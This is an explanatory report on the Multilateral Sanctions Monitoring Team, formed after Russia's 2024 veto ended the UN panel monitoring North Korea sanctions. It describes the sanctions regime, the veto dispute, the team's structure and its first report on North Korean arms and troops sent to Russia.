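# The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team on North Korea, and whether AI monitoring could follow its pattern

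## UN sanctions on North Korea and the panel that monitored them until 2024

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) is a group of eleven states that investigates breaches of United Nations sanctions on North Korea and publishes its findings. Its members, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed it outside the UN in October 2024, about seven months after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's own monitoring body, the Panel of Experts. The team does the same job the panel did for fifteen years. Its record is also relevant to how states might monitor the development of artificial intelligence if the UN could not agree to do so.

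### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the UN's fifteen-member body for matters of war and peace. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Unlike most UN bodies, the Council can impose obligations on states. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members, including the great majority that have no seat on the Council, agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. This agreement obliges them to carry out the sanctions on North Korea. The Council adopted those sanctions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, and specifically Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force.

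Security Council decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes in favour and no vote against, known as a veto, from a permanent member. According to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text still passes if it has nine votes. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is deciding on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI or Article 52. This duty does not apply to Chapter VII decisions, so a permanent member may vote on whether the UN should continue investigating that member's own conduct.

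### What the sanctions forbid

North Korea (in UN documents the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) first tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council responded with resolution 1718. By December 2017, after five more nuclear tests and many missile launches, the Council had adopted nine more sanctions resolutions. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), lists all ten: 1718 (2006), 1874 (2009), 2087 and 2094 (2013), 2270 and 2321 (2016), and 2356, 2371, 2375 and 2397 (2017). Russia and China voted for all of them. In 2016 the Russian ambassador called the new measures "quite harsh" but supported them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016).

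The arms embargo covers both sales to North Korea and purchases from it, and the Council built it up in stages. Resolution 1718 barred states from selling to North Korea, or buying from it, heavy weapons such as tanks, large-calibre artillery, warships and missiles. In 2009 resolution 1874 extended the ban on buying to all weapons, and the ban on selling to everything except small arms. Resolution 2270 added small arms to the ban on selling in 2016. If a state takes delivery of North Korean shells today, both that state and North Korea are in breach of the embargo.

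Military training falls under the same three resolutions. The ban refers to the "provision, manufacture, maintenance or use" of arms, which is broad enough to cover teaching a soldier to fire a howitzer. In resolution 2270, the Council clarified that states may not host North Korean trainers or advisers for military, paramilitary or police training. The team reads the three resolutions together as a broad prohibition on giving military training to North Korea or receiving it from North Korea.

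Coal was North Korea's largest source of foreign income. Resolution 2270 placed the first limits on exports of coal and iron ore, and in August 2017 resolution 2371 banned them outright.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, the last of the ten sanctions resolutions, limits North Korea's annual imports to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum products, starting in 2018, and 4 million barrels of crude oil. States that deliver refined products must notify the UN every thirty days. UN staff add up the notifications, warn all states when the total reaches 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the refined products limit, and tell them to stop deliveries at 95 per cent. If a supplier does not report, the official total can stay below that threshold, and the order to stop is never sent. The panel found that deliveries of refined products had exceeded the limit in every year from 2018.

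Another major target of the sanctions is North Korean labour abroad. Resolution 2375 required states to stop issuing work permits to North Koreans, and resolution 2397 gave states 24 months, until 22 December 2019, to send home those already earning money on their territory. The panel's March 2024 report put the number of North Koreans still working abroad at more than 100,000, in about forty countries.

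In addition to these bans, the Council keeps a sanctions list of people, firms and ships. Adding a name to the list is called designation, and for a person it can mean frozen assets and a travel ban. Banks may not hold correspondent accounts for North Korean banks without approval. States must seize and inspect a ship in one of their ports if they have reasonable grounds to think it took part in a breach.

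When the Council "decides" in a resolution that states shall do something, they have a duty under Article 25 to do it, while "calls upon" and "urges" generally express a request. In 2009 the Council called upon states to inspect cargo going to and from North Korea, and by 2016 it had decided that they must.

### Why a veto could end the panel and leave the sanctions standing

The sanctions have no end date. In resolution 2397 the Council said it would keep North Korea's conduct under review and was ready to "strengthen, modify, suspend or lift" the measures, but each of those steps requires a new resolution. Any one of the United States, Britain or France could therefore keep the sanctions in force by vetoing any resolution to lift them.

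The panel, by contrast, would expire unless the Council renewed it. The Council created it in 2009 for "an initial period of one year" and then extended its mandate, the formal authority to investigate, by about a year at a time. Each extension needed a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Renewal looked routine for a long time; the 2018 extension, for example, was unanimous. But the extension passed in March 2023 ran only until 30 April 2024, and Russia vetoed the next one.

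Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019, told Wit (2024), in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, that the veto did not directly change the existing framework. States remain legally bound by the sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* also notes, and the committee that oversees them still exists. Russia could end the panel with its vote alone because the panel had a fixed term. If the Council had set up the panel without one in 2009, Russia would have needed nine votes to abolish it.

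### The committee and the panel at work

That committee, called the 1718 Committee after the first resolution, has the same fifteen members as the Council. According to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024), it acts on reports of breaches, grants exemptions, makes designations and examines the panel's reports. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, whereas only the five permanent members can do so in the Council.

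The panel was the committee's investigative staff. Paragraph 26 of resolution 1874 provided for up to seven experts, acting "under the direction of the Committee" (United Nations, *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms*, 2009). The Council added an eighth seat in 2013 (committee's annual report to the UN Security Council, 2018). The UN Secretary-General chose the experts in consultation with the committee, which gave the Council's members a say in the appointments.

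Experts on UN sanctions panels are supposed to serve as independent individuals, but nationality counted for more than usual on the North Korea panel. According to the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, it always included someone from each of the Security Council's five permanent members, plus Japan and South Korea. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* lists the panel's eight members as of April 2018. A British expert on air transport coordinated the group. A Russian covered customs and export controls, a Chinese expert covered conventional arms and non-nuclear weapons of mass destruction, and an American covered finance. The French, Japanese and South Korean members covered missiles, nuclear issues and non-proliferation policy, and a South African covered shipping.

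The panel's investigations began with information from governments, UN bodies and what the Council called "other interested parties". States had to report cargo seizures, oil deliveries and the number of workers sent home, and the panel could check those reports against other evidence, some of which came from public or commercial sources. James Byrne, who heads the Open Source Centre, a London non-profit that investigates with material anyone can obtain or buy, told the UN Security Council's *9912th meeting* (2025) that the panel had worked in much the same way as his team. His team overlays high-resolution satellite images on ships' tracking signals to identify vessels that have stopped transmitting or are faking their position.

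When its information had gaps, the panel wrote to governments to request more. It could also ask to inspect evidence itself. In April 2024, in the last weeks of the mandate, three of its experts went to Ukraine to determine the origin of a missile that had hit Kharkiv that January. They told the committee that it was a North Korean Hwasong-11 and that its transfer to Russia breached the embargo, according to Reuters.

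Ukraine wanted that visit, but a government that did not want one could decline, because the panel could not compel access to evidence. In paragraph 27 of resolution 1874, the Council only "urges" states to cooperate with the panel and supply the information they have. According to the United Nations' account of the panel's work, states are "encouraged" to answer requests promptly and to invite the experts to inspect seized goods. The panel could not enter a port, open a container or demand a bank's records. It could recommend a designation, but only the committee or the Council could make one, and enforcement was up to states.

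Resolution 2397 contains one firmer duty. A state that suspects North Korea of moving illicit cargo may ask other states for shipping information, and those states "shall respond as promptly as possible". The panel's role was to help the committee coordinate these requests. The right to make them belongs to states and did not end with the panel.

The experts had to agree on the text of their reports. 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) describes a strict version of this rule, in which the panel could publish nothing without every expert's consent. In its later years the panel produced a midterm and a final report each year, and each went to the committee for discussion before going to the Council. In 2018, for example, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2407 (2018)* gave the panel until 3 August to submit its midterm report to the committee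 and until 7 September to submit it to the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2018). Publication could take far longer. The panel dated its first final report 12 May 2010, but the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), which made it an official document, came out on 5 November. The team counts twenty published reports between 2010 and 2024, so the panel did not publish two every year.

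According to a 38 North analysis, "literally nothing" happened at UN level in response to a panel report or recommendation. That seems too sweeping for the early years. When the Council adopted resolution 2270 in 2016, Ukraine's ambassador said that the text reflected the panel's findings. The claim fits the later period much better, since the United States told the Council in May 2025 that the sanctions committee had not updated its list of designated ships since 2018. The panel's reports were used more outside the UN. Crisis Group notes that many governments drew on them to improve their customs and export controls, and that companies used them to check whom they were dealing with.

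### Rivals inside the panel

There is a serious argument for including Russian and Chinese experts on the panel, even though it would have to investigate Russian and Chinese firms. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* quotes the view that these members supplied a "challenge function" which was often inconvenient but "made the final consensus more powerful". The experts with the most reason to object had seen the evidence, had every chance to challenge it, and had let the finding stand. A government with no stake in the dispute, asked to remove a ship from its register, would therefore find it hard to dismiss the finding as Western propaganda.

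The drawback was that the same people could keep a finding out. The experts' UN contracts required them to be impartial, but Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who coordinated the panel from May 2021 to April 2023, said the Chinese and Russian members were "obviously influenced by the views of their own capital cities", according to *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*. He said they worked to keep out anything that Beijing or Moscow would not accept. Penton-Voak is hardly a neutral witness, because he had to give up the post in a disagreement over the coordinator's role, as NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* reports. But both 38 North analyses also describe Russia and China blocking findings, and the Taipei Times (2024) reported that even the panel's supporters thought its work was increasingly constrained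 and blamed the Chinese and Russian members.

If that is right, a finding against a Chinese trading company was strong evidence, since it had stayed in the report after a Chinese reviewer read it. But readers could infer almost nothing when a report had no such finding, because nobody outside the panel could tell whether the company had a clean record or a paragraph had been deleted.

Having an expert on the panel did not commit Russia to its findings either. Before the veto, the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, dismissed the experts' work as "analyzing newspaper headlines and poor quality photos", although the panel had always included a Russian. Including experts from rival states gave the panel some extra credibility with third countries, but little with the rival governments themselves.

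The blocking had limits too. The panel's last report, released on 7 March 2024, has some thirty paragraphs on arms transfers between North Korea and Russia and discusses the Russian-flagged ships suspected of carrying the cargo. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate three weeks later.

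## Russia's veto of March 2024 and the founding of the team

### The panel's last report

The panel's last report, dated 7 March 2024, is 615 pages long. The UN Security Council's 1718 Committee (2024) briefed UN members on it on 20 March, just after it came out. Much of it covered familiar subjects, such as oil imports and workers abroad. The panel was also investigating 58 cyberattacks, worth about $3 billion, on cryptocurrency companies, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

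Russia was the newer subject of the panel's reports. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) refers anyone who doubts why Russia wanted the panel gone to the annexes on two merchant ships, the Angara and the Maria. Governments had told the panel that the Angara was a known ammunition carrier. It had taken hundreds of 20-foot containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunay, in the Russian Far East.

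The panel reported that it was still investigating the shipments. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) describes the panel as open about how hard the trade was to measure. The panel also tried to be even-handed, and mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system. So in March 2024 the experts had strong leads against Russia but no finished case, and another year's mandate would have given them time to build one.

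### What Russia asked for

That mandate was due to expire on 30 April. The United States, which drafts the Council's texts on North Korea, circulated a first draft of the renewal on 26 February. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2024), all fifteen members then held three rounds of talks in March. The United States twice put a draft "under silence", a procedure in which a text stands unless someone objects by a deadline, and China and Russia objected both times.

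Russia's main request was a sunset clause, under which the sanctions themselves would lapse each year unless the Council renewed them. Under the existing rules, a Western veto could keep the sanctions in place. In effect, Russia was offering one more year of the panel in exchange for the power to end all the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal. Green and colleagues thought the proposal looked designed to fail, though other Council members hoped it was an opening bid.

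China asked to drop the panel's midterm report and to have the committee report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90. It also wanted the committee to endorse each panel report before the Council received it. This last change would have mattered most, because under the committee's consensus rule any one member could then have blocked a report permanently.

The United States made some concessions. Its final text (UN Security Council, *United States of America*, 2024) kept the midterm report but made it confidential, with an oral briefing for all UN members by 20 September. The text gave China its 120 days and offered Russia a sentence declaring the Council "prepared to review" the sanctions by 30 April 2025. Malta's representative called the changes "a set of significant compromises". That was true for China, but Russia got very little, because the sanctions would continue if a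 review ended in deadlock. Under a sunset clause, a deadlock would have ended them.

A smaller dispute concerned incident reports, which cover a single event such as a missile launch. Some of the panel's own members had questioned whether it had the authority to write them. South Korea proposed a sentence confirming that it did, but China and Russia opposed the wording, and the final draft only encouraged the panel to keep the committee "informed" of breaches. Four weeks after the vote, three of the panel's experts submitted an incident report about a missile in Ukraine.

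Washington, Tokyo and Seoul had hoped that concessions to Beijing would persuade China to restrain Russia, or at least vote for the text. But Russia's sunset demand seems to have surprised Chinese diplomats too, and they said they had no leverage to stop a veto. The United States postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more talks, but these did not change the text.

### The vote and the two accounts of it

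On 28 March thirteen members voted for the renewal, Russia voted against it and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* summarises what each side said in the chamber.

The Russian ambassador, Nebenzia, argued mostly about the sanctions. He said that the situation around the Korean Peninsula had "changed fundamentally" and that the sanctions had become "detached from reality". He said they had not achieved their stated aims or encouraged dialogue, and they placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He objected that North Korea alone faced open-ended sanctions, and said it was "high time" to update them. He said the panel was "now a weapon" that served the West and busied itself with "trivial matters", and he saw no "added value" in its work. After the vote, he said Western states wanted to keep the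 panel "to channel unfounded insinuations against the Russian Federation".

China's representative made a milder version of the argument, saying that sanctions "should not be set in stone or be indefinite". In October 2021 China had circulated a draft resolution to ease them, with Russian support, and it now asked the Council to look at the draft again.

The Western account is that Russia cast the veto to protect itself. The American representative said Russia broke with fourteen years of unanimous renewals because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. Britain's representative said Russia wanted "the freedom to evade and breach sanctions" to get weapons for use in Ukraine, and South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States said in a joint statement the same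 day, which the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN published, that "Russia chose to silence" the panel's reporting on Moscow's violations. Ukraine's foreign minister called the veto "a guilty plea", according to TRT World's *US, S Korea slam Russia for using veto*.

Russia's complaint about the sanctions predated its invasion of Ukraine, as it had backed the Chinese draft since 2021. It also tried to narrow the panel's work during the 2023 renewal, the Arms Control Association reports. Yet Russia voted for the panel in both March 2022 and March 2023. By the next vote, North Korean arms had begun to reach Russia, in September 2023 according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, and the panel had begun to investigate. Ending the panel left every sanction in force, so it did nothing for ordinary North Koreans.

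Russia had already vetoed UN sanctions on Mali in August 2023, after the panel of experts on Mali reported on Wagner, the Russian paramilitary group. None of this proves a motive, but the Western account, unlike Nebenzia's reasons, explains why the veto came in 2024.

### The General Assembly debate

Under a resolution of April 2022, a veto in the Security Council leads to a debate in the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members sit and none has a veto. The debate on Russia's veto took place on 11 April. According to the official summary, the UN General Assembly's *The 68th and 69th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (2024), 55 delegations spoke, four of them for groups of states. A "significant number" denounced the veto, while others said the panel's investigations had lacked impartiality. Speakers also said that many states cannot check for themselves whether their ports or banks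 are helping North Korea, and had relied on the panel to tell them. Several delegations asked the Assembly to consider continuing the panel's functions after 30 April.

Russia announced its own draft resolution during the debate and circulated it the next day. The draft would have renewed the panel for a year and declared it imperative that the Council decide on "updating the parameters" of the sanctions. This complicates the Western account a little, because Russia had no need to offer the panel another year if it only wanted to get rid of it. But the offer carried little risk for Russia, because the United States had already refused to change the sanctions in exchange for renewing the panel. The draft gained little support, and Russia appears to have paused work on it on 30 April, the day the panel's mandate expired.

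### The missile in Kharkiv

In its last month, the panel examined the most direct evidence yet of North Korean weapons in the war in Ukraine. A missile had hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. Within days, the regional prosecutor's office showed fragments to journalists and said they did not match Russian models.

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remnants in January and February and concluded that they were North Korean. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team lists some of the organisation's reasons: the unusual actuators that move the jet vanes (small fins in the exhaust that steer the missile), the pattern of bolts around the igniter, and Korean characters on the barometers.

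Three of the panel's experts inspected the debris in April and sent the committee a 32-page report dated 25 April. According to Reuters' *UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024), they concluded that the debris came from a missile of the Hwasong-11 series, which North Korea first tested publicly in 2019. They found no evidence that Russia had made the missile, but they "could not independently identify from where the missile was launched, nor by whom".

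The experts' only evidence of the launch site was trajectory data from the Ukrainian authorities, which pointed to Russian territory. They wrote that if Russian forces had controlled the missile, Russian nationals had probably procured it, in breach of the arms embargo. Security Council Report's forecast for May left out that condition and said the missile "appeared to have been procured by Russian nationals", which is firmer than the experts' wording as quoted by Reuters.

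The Russian state news agency TASS cited a UN source who said that "core specialists" had not prepared the report, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine* (2024). This objection concerns the choice of experts, not the identification of the debris, which Conflict Armament Research had made separately.

The public learned of the findings because Reuters saw a copy of the report. When the eleven states described the visit in the team's first report a year later, they attributed the finding to the press and cited the Reuters article.

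The eight experts stopped work on 30 April. A few days later North Korea's ambassador to the UN predicted that any second or third panel would also "meet self-destruction with the passage of time".

### Four ways to replace the panel

Diplomats began considering substitutes before the veto. On a trip to Japan and South Korea in mid-April, the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said her government was working on something in the General Assembly, pressing the UN Secretary-General "to do something out of his office", and looking at options outside the UN.

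She did not mention the simplest option, which was to let the 1718 Committee carry on alone. The committee had always had the right to gather evidence from other sources, and an energetic chair could have asked governments, researchers and UN agencies for information. But the committee decided by consensus, so Russia or China could have stopped the chair from even inviting a speaker.

A body created by the General Assembly looked more promising. Article 12 of the UN Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but the two have long worked on the same matters in parallel, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice accepted that practice as consistent with the Charter. The Assembly also had a good precedent from December 2016, when it created a body to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria after Russia and China had vetoed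 a Council resolution referring the situation there to the International Criminal Court. Security Council Report outlined a possible version for North Korea, in which investigators would report to the Secretary-General, who would pass their reports to the committee or to the Council's president.

According to Green and colleagues, Japan and South Korea doubted that a solid majority of the Assembly would support the idea. Many members regard North-East Asia as remote from their concerns, and African states rarely speak in Assembly debates on North Korea. The war in Gaza had also made it hard to pass anything the United States sponsored in the Assembly. The body would also have needed a source of funding. China opposed the plan, arguing that peace and security are the Council's responsibility. Green and colleagues thought this objection might be useful, because China might agree to a more active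 committee, which it could still control, to keep the Assembly out.

The proposal for the Secretary-General's office never became as concrete. Thomas-Greenfield gave no details of what she wanted the office to do. A Secretariat unit of any size would have needed money, and the Assembly approves the UN's budget, so this option would probably have needed the same doubtful majority.

The remaining option was a coalition outside the UN, which didn't need the Security Council's approval. Western and allied forces were already patrolling at sea for sanctions evasion, and two days before the veto the United States and South Korea had launched a joint task force against North Korea's illicit oil purchases. In May 2024 Green and colleagues suggested an office in a neutral country, staffed by people from states that are not American allies. It would collect reports of breaches and have a willing UN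 member pass them to the Council. They expected Russia and China to dismiss its work anyway. They also thought governments and companies might make less use of reports without official UN standing, but that a coalition might still be the best option available.

*New multinational body launched to monitor North Korea sanctions* (Seo, 2024) reports that South Korea, the United States and Japan first considered a body under the UN General Assembly because it would have had more authority. They dropped the idea because the body would take too long to set up and might need a new resolution every year. A South Korean official said there was "no time to delay in filling the monitoring gap", and added that a body outside the UN would be free of the Security Council's power struggles and of fixed reporting dates.

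The argument from speed is weaker than it sounds. The eleven states took almost seven months after the veto to announce the team, and published its first report thirteen months after the panel closed. The worry about yearly renewals is easier to understand, since the panel had just ended because its fixed term was not renewed, although no single state could have blocked an extension in the Assembly. The doubts about votes probably mattered at least as much. A defeat in the Assembly, or a narrow win with many abstentions, would have suggested that much of the world did not mind losing the panel.

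### The founding statement and the eleven members

South Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Hong-kyun, announced the team in Seoul on 16 October 2024, together with Japan's vice foreign minister, US Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell, and ambassadors from the other eight states. North Korea had blown up the roads linking it to the South the day before.

The MSMT's founding text, the *Joint Statement on Establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, is three paragraphs long. In it, the eleven governments state their intention to establish a mechanism "to monitor and report violations and evasions" of the measures in the Security Council's resolutions. Its stated goal is to assist the full implementation of the UN sanctions "by publishing information based on rigorous inquiry into sanctions violations and evasions attempts".

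This is a modest purpose, since the eleven governments claim no right to add to the Council's rules or to interpret them for others. Their only stated tool is publication. They do not mention inspections or designations, ask other governments to answer the team's questions, or promise to report to the Council or the committee. They also set no end date, so the team does not depend on a yearly vote as the panel did.

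The members are the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada), South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. None is from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, and the team lacks the staff from non-allied states that Green and colleagues had in mind. Of the thirteen Council members that voted to keep the panel, only five joined the team that replaced it: the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. The other eight, including Algeria, Guyana, Sierra Leone and Switzerland, did not join.

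South Korea's foreign ministry said the team was open to more members, including countries in the Global South, according to Daum's *New multilateral N. Korea sanctions monitoring team debuts in Seoul*. Kim did not rule out bringing the team into the UN later. Sources told Seo that the founders had not consulted China or Russia. Campbell argued that the absence of those two countries would do little harm because others had always been the most active in monitoring. He said the team might do better than the panel, whose work Russia in particular had hindered.

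### How the team is organised

The South Korean ministry described the team as a "coalition of countries that have voluntarily decided to work together", whereas the panel had consisted of independent experts appointed by the Secretary-General. The Australian Foreign Minister's *New monitoring team for violations of UN sanctions on North Korea* (2024) calls the team "member state-led". Two weeks after the team was announced, the participating states were still settling its working methods, according to Security Council Report's *November 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

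The team's steering committee first met in Washington on 19 February 2025, as the joint statement from the meeting confirms (MSMT, 2025). Stars and Stripes (2025) put the meeting on a Thursday, but 19 February was a Wednesday. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives no year for the meeting and mentions it straight after a briefing held in January 2026, so a reader could easily place it in 2026.

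In that statement the governments also changed the team's purpose slightly, saying it would publish information on "successful enforcement efforts" as well as on breaches. They said that Russia had cast the veto, which they had not done in October, and warned of threats from "those that facilitate" North Korea's violations. They also called for more countries to join, according to Stars and Stripes.

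In their two joint statements, the governments do not say how many people work for the team, who employs them or where they are based, and they do not give a budget or name a chair. They also do not explain how the eleven agree on a finding, so it is unclear whether one government can keep a paragraph out of a report. The team has a website, and its reports compile information from the participating states. But in May 2026, fifteen months after the first meeting, Security Council Report was still suggesting that the members could make the team more credible by explaining more about how it operates.

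With the panel, outsiders at least knew who the experts were and that all of them had to agree on the text.

### Three tests for the team

Two months after the steering committee met, Christopher J. Watterson wrote in 38 North that to succeed, the team would have to stay impartial, get cooperation from a wide range of outsiders, and make sure its findings led to action.

Watterson expected the team to report more freely on Russian and Chinese firms than the panel had, since neither government could now block a finding. But he worried that, with no Russian or Chinese colleague to challenge the evidence, members might use accusations of helping North Korea as a "cudgel" against states they opposed for other reasons. He also worried that they might go easy on some offenders. Many of the eleven member states trade heavily with China and could fear retaliation, and the United States might spare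 Russian firms to protect ceasefire talks over Ukraine. Outsiders would find this leniency harder to detect, as they had with the panel.

Cooperation matters because the panel had depended on answers from governments that took no side between Russia and the West. Watterson thought most of them would now ignore the team's requests, because extra enforcement costs money, few of these governments care much about North Korea's weapons, and helping could look like siding with the West. He expected multinational companies to be more responsive, since a firm caught dealing with North Korea risks losing access to Western banks. Companies can check their own customers and cargoes, but this leaves a large gap because only a government can seize a ship in its port or expel workers.

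Watterson allowed that publication does some good by itself, because it warns banks and customs officers about new methods of evasion and shames the firms involved. He had little hope that the 1718 Committee would act, since Russia and China could block any new designation there. He thought action was more likely to come from members with their own autonomous sanctions, such as the United States, Japan and Australia. American action would depend partly on President Trump, who had blocked new sanctions on North Korea in his first term and, since returning to office, had boasted of his "great relationship" with Kim Jong Un. Watterson thought Trump might neglect the team or might build up sanctions as leverage for a deal, and declined to predict which.

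## The first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia (May 2025)

The team published its first report, numbered MSMT/2025/1, on 29 May 2025. It covers January 2024 to April 2025 and deals mostly with the arms trade between North Korea and Russia, which the panel was still investigating when it closed. The eleven states had never promised to report to the Security Council, but they sent the report to the Council's president the same day. In their covering letter, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 29 May 2025* (2025), they wrote that the team "does not replace the Panel" and encouraged the 1718 Committee to consider the findings.

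### The findings and the resolutions they involve

According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, Russian-flagged cargo ships carried up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds out of North Korea in 49 shipments between 1 January and mid-December 2024. Trains then took the rounds to depots in south-western Russia. Since September 2023, North Korea had sent more than 20,000 containers of munitions, in calibres from 82 mm to 170 mm, and related goods. In 2024 it also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles, some anti-tank missiles, and more than 200 vehicles, including long-range guns and rocket launchers.

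All of these deliveries put both countries in breach of the ban on buying North Korean arms in paragraph 8(b) of resolution 1718 and in resolution 1874. North Korea also breaches resolution 1718 by making the missiles, because the resolution forbids it to have a ballistic missile programme.

Russia also sent North Korea short-range air defence systems, jamming equipment and at least one Pantsir, a combat vehicle that shoots down aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. These transfers breach paragraph 8(a) of resolution 1718, as well as resolutions 1874 and 2270. The team adds that Russia gave North Korea data on how the North Korean missiles had performed, which helped North Korea improve their guidance. The team treats this as a breach of the arms embargo too, but the ban on technical advice and assistance in paragraph 8(c) seems to fit better, since data is not a weapon.

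The team estimates that North Korea sent over 11,000 troops to Russia in late 2024 and more than 3,000 between January and March 2025. It argues that Russian forces breached sanctions by training them in artillery, drones and trench clearing, because paragraph 8(c), with the later resolutions, bans giving North Korea military training. It does not claim that sending the troops was itself a breach.

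The remaining findings are shorter:

- Russia supplied refined petroleum far above the yearly limit in paragraph 5 of resolution 2397.
- Two North Korean banks on the UN sanctions list made payments through rouble accounts at MRB Bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, contrary to paragraph 33 of resolution 2270.
- Kim Jong Sik, a munitions official on the sanctions list, attended an arms fair in Moscow in August 2024 despite the travel ban in paragraph 8(e) of resolution 1718.
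- North Korea sought Russian visas for 8,000 workers in 2024, despite the limits on its labour abroad in resolutions 2375 and 2397.

The team also names four ships, the Angara, the Maria, the Lady R and the Maia-1, and gives each one's IMO number, which stays the same for the ship's life even if its name or flag changes. It lists the tail and serial numbers of six Russian aircraft, three Ilyushin Il-76s and three Antonov An-124s, that carried ballistic missiles and related cargo in November and December 2023. A port or an insurer can look up these numbers to identify a ship or aircraft, but they don't prove what it carried, so readers have to trust the team about the cargo.

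The report ends with eight recommendations to "the international community". The most practical repeat the panel's earlier advice to maritime authorities, such as inspecting North Korean cargo ships for conversions that let them carry fuel, and sharing lists of suspect tankers. Another is for governments to seek new designations in the 1718 Committee, where Russia can block them. This recommendation includes no proposed names.

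### Claims from unnamed governments

The report has 36 numbered paragraphs of findings. In 19 of them, the team attributes a claim to "an MSMT participating state" without naming it. A reader cannot tell whether the source is the United States or New Zealand, or how that government knows. The team attributes a figure to "another" participating state only once, in discussing workers, so the rest could all come from one intelligence service or from several. The team gives no reason for withholding the names, though protecting intelligence sources is the obvious one.

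Some of the report's footnotes reveal which government a claim came from. For the 3,000 additional troops, the team cites a story by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, whose headline attributes the number to South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff. For six people and firms that arranged arms shipments, it cites a US Treasury press release. For the air defence equipment, it cites another Yonhap story, which quotes South Korea's top security adviser. In each case the original source is a government that belongs to the team, so the footnote helps a reader trace the claim but does not independently confirm it.

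The outside evidence comes mainly from two British organisations, the Open Source Centre (OSC) for ammunition and oil and Conflict Armament Research for missile parts. Both have some connection to the dispute. The BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* (2024) reports that Eric Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, sits on the OSC's board. Three weeks before the report came out, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that the OSC's own website describes its work as promoting British security interests, according to the meeting record. These concerns matter less when the OSC publishes its images and explains how it counted, because readers don't then have to take its word for the findings.

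### The missile remains

The missile remains are the strongest evidence in the report, because anyone can compare photographs of the wreckage with photographs that North Korea released. In August 2023 North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un visiting the February 11 Plant, which makes Hwasong-11 missiles. The missile hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024, and investigators photographed the wreckage on 10 and 11 January.

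Conflict Armament Research's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) compares the two groups of pictures. Both show a disc at the front of the motor with 20 bolts evenly spaced around it. The tail section is 110 cm across, compared with about 95 cm for the Iskander, a comparable Russian missile. The devices that move the steering vanes also differ from the Iskander's in size, shape and construction.

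The panel experts who went to Kyiv that April took their own measurements, and two of them later published the results with an independent weapons specialist in *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans, 2026). The paper reports 45 bolts around the engine nozzle and eight connecting yokes at the front, both matching the factory pictures. The experts also looked for signs of Russian manufacture, such as Cyrillic lettering or the Iskander's usual marking, 9M723, and found none.

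Several parts carried the number 112. Conflict Armament Research thought it might refer to the February 11 Plant or to the year 112 in North Korea's calendar, which is 2023. Later finds make the year much more likely. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* describes another missile, which Ukrainians recovered in August 2024, with a part marked 113, and a factory is unlikely to change its number every year. The panel's experts had also recorded two longer numbers on the Kharkiv missile, 1120801 and 1120901, which Sue and colleagues read as 1 August and 1 September 2023. If so, the missile landed in Kharkiv about four months after North Korea made those parts.

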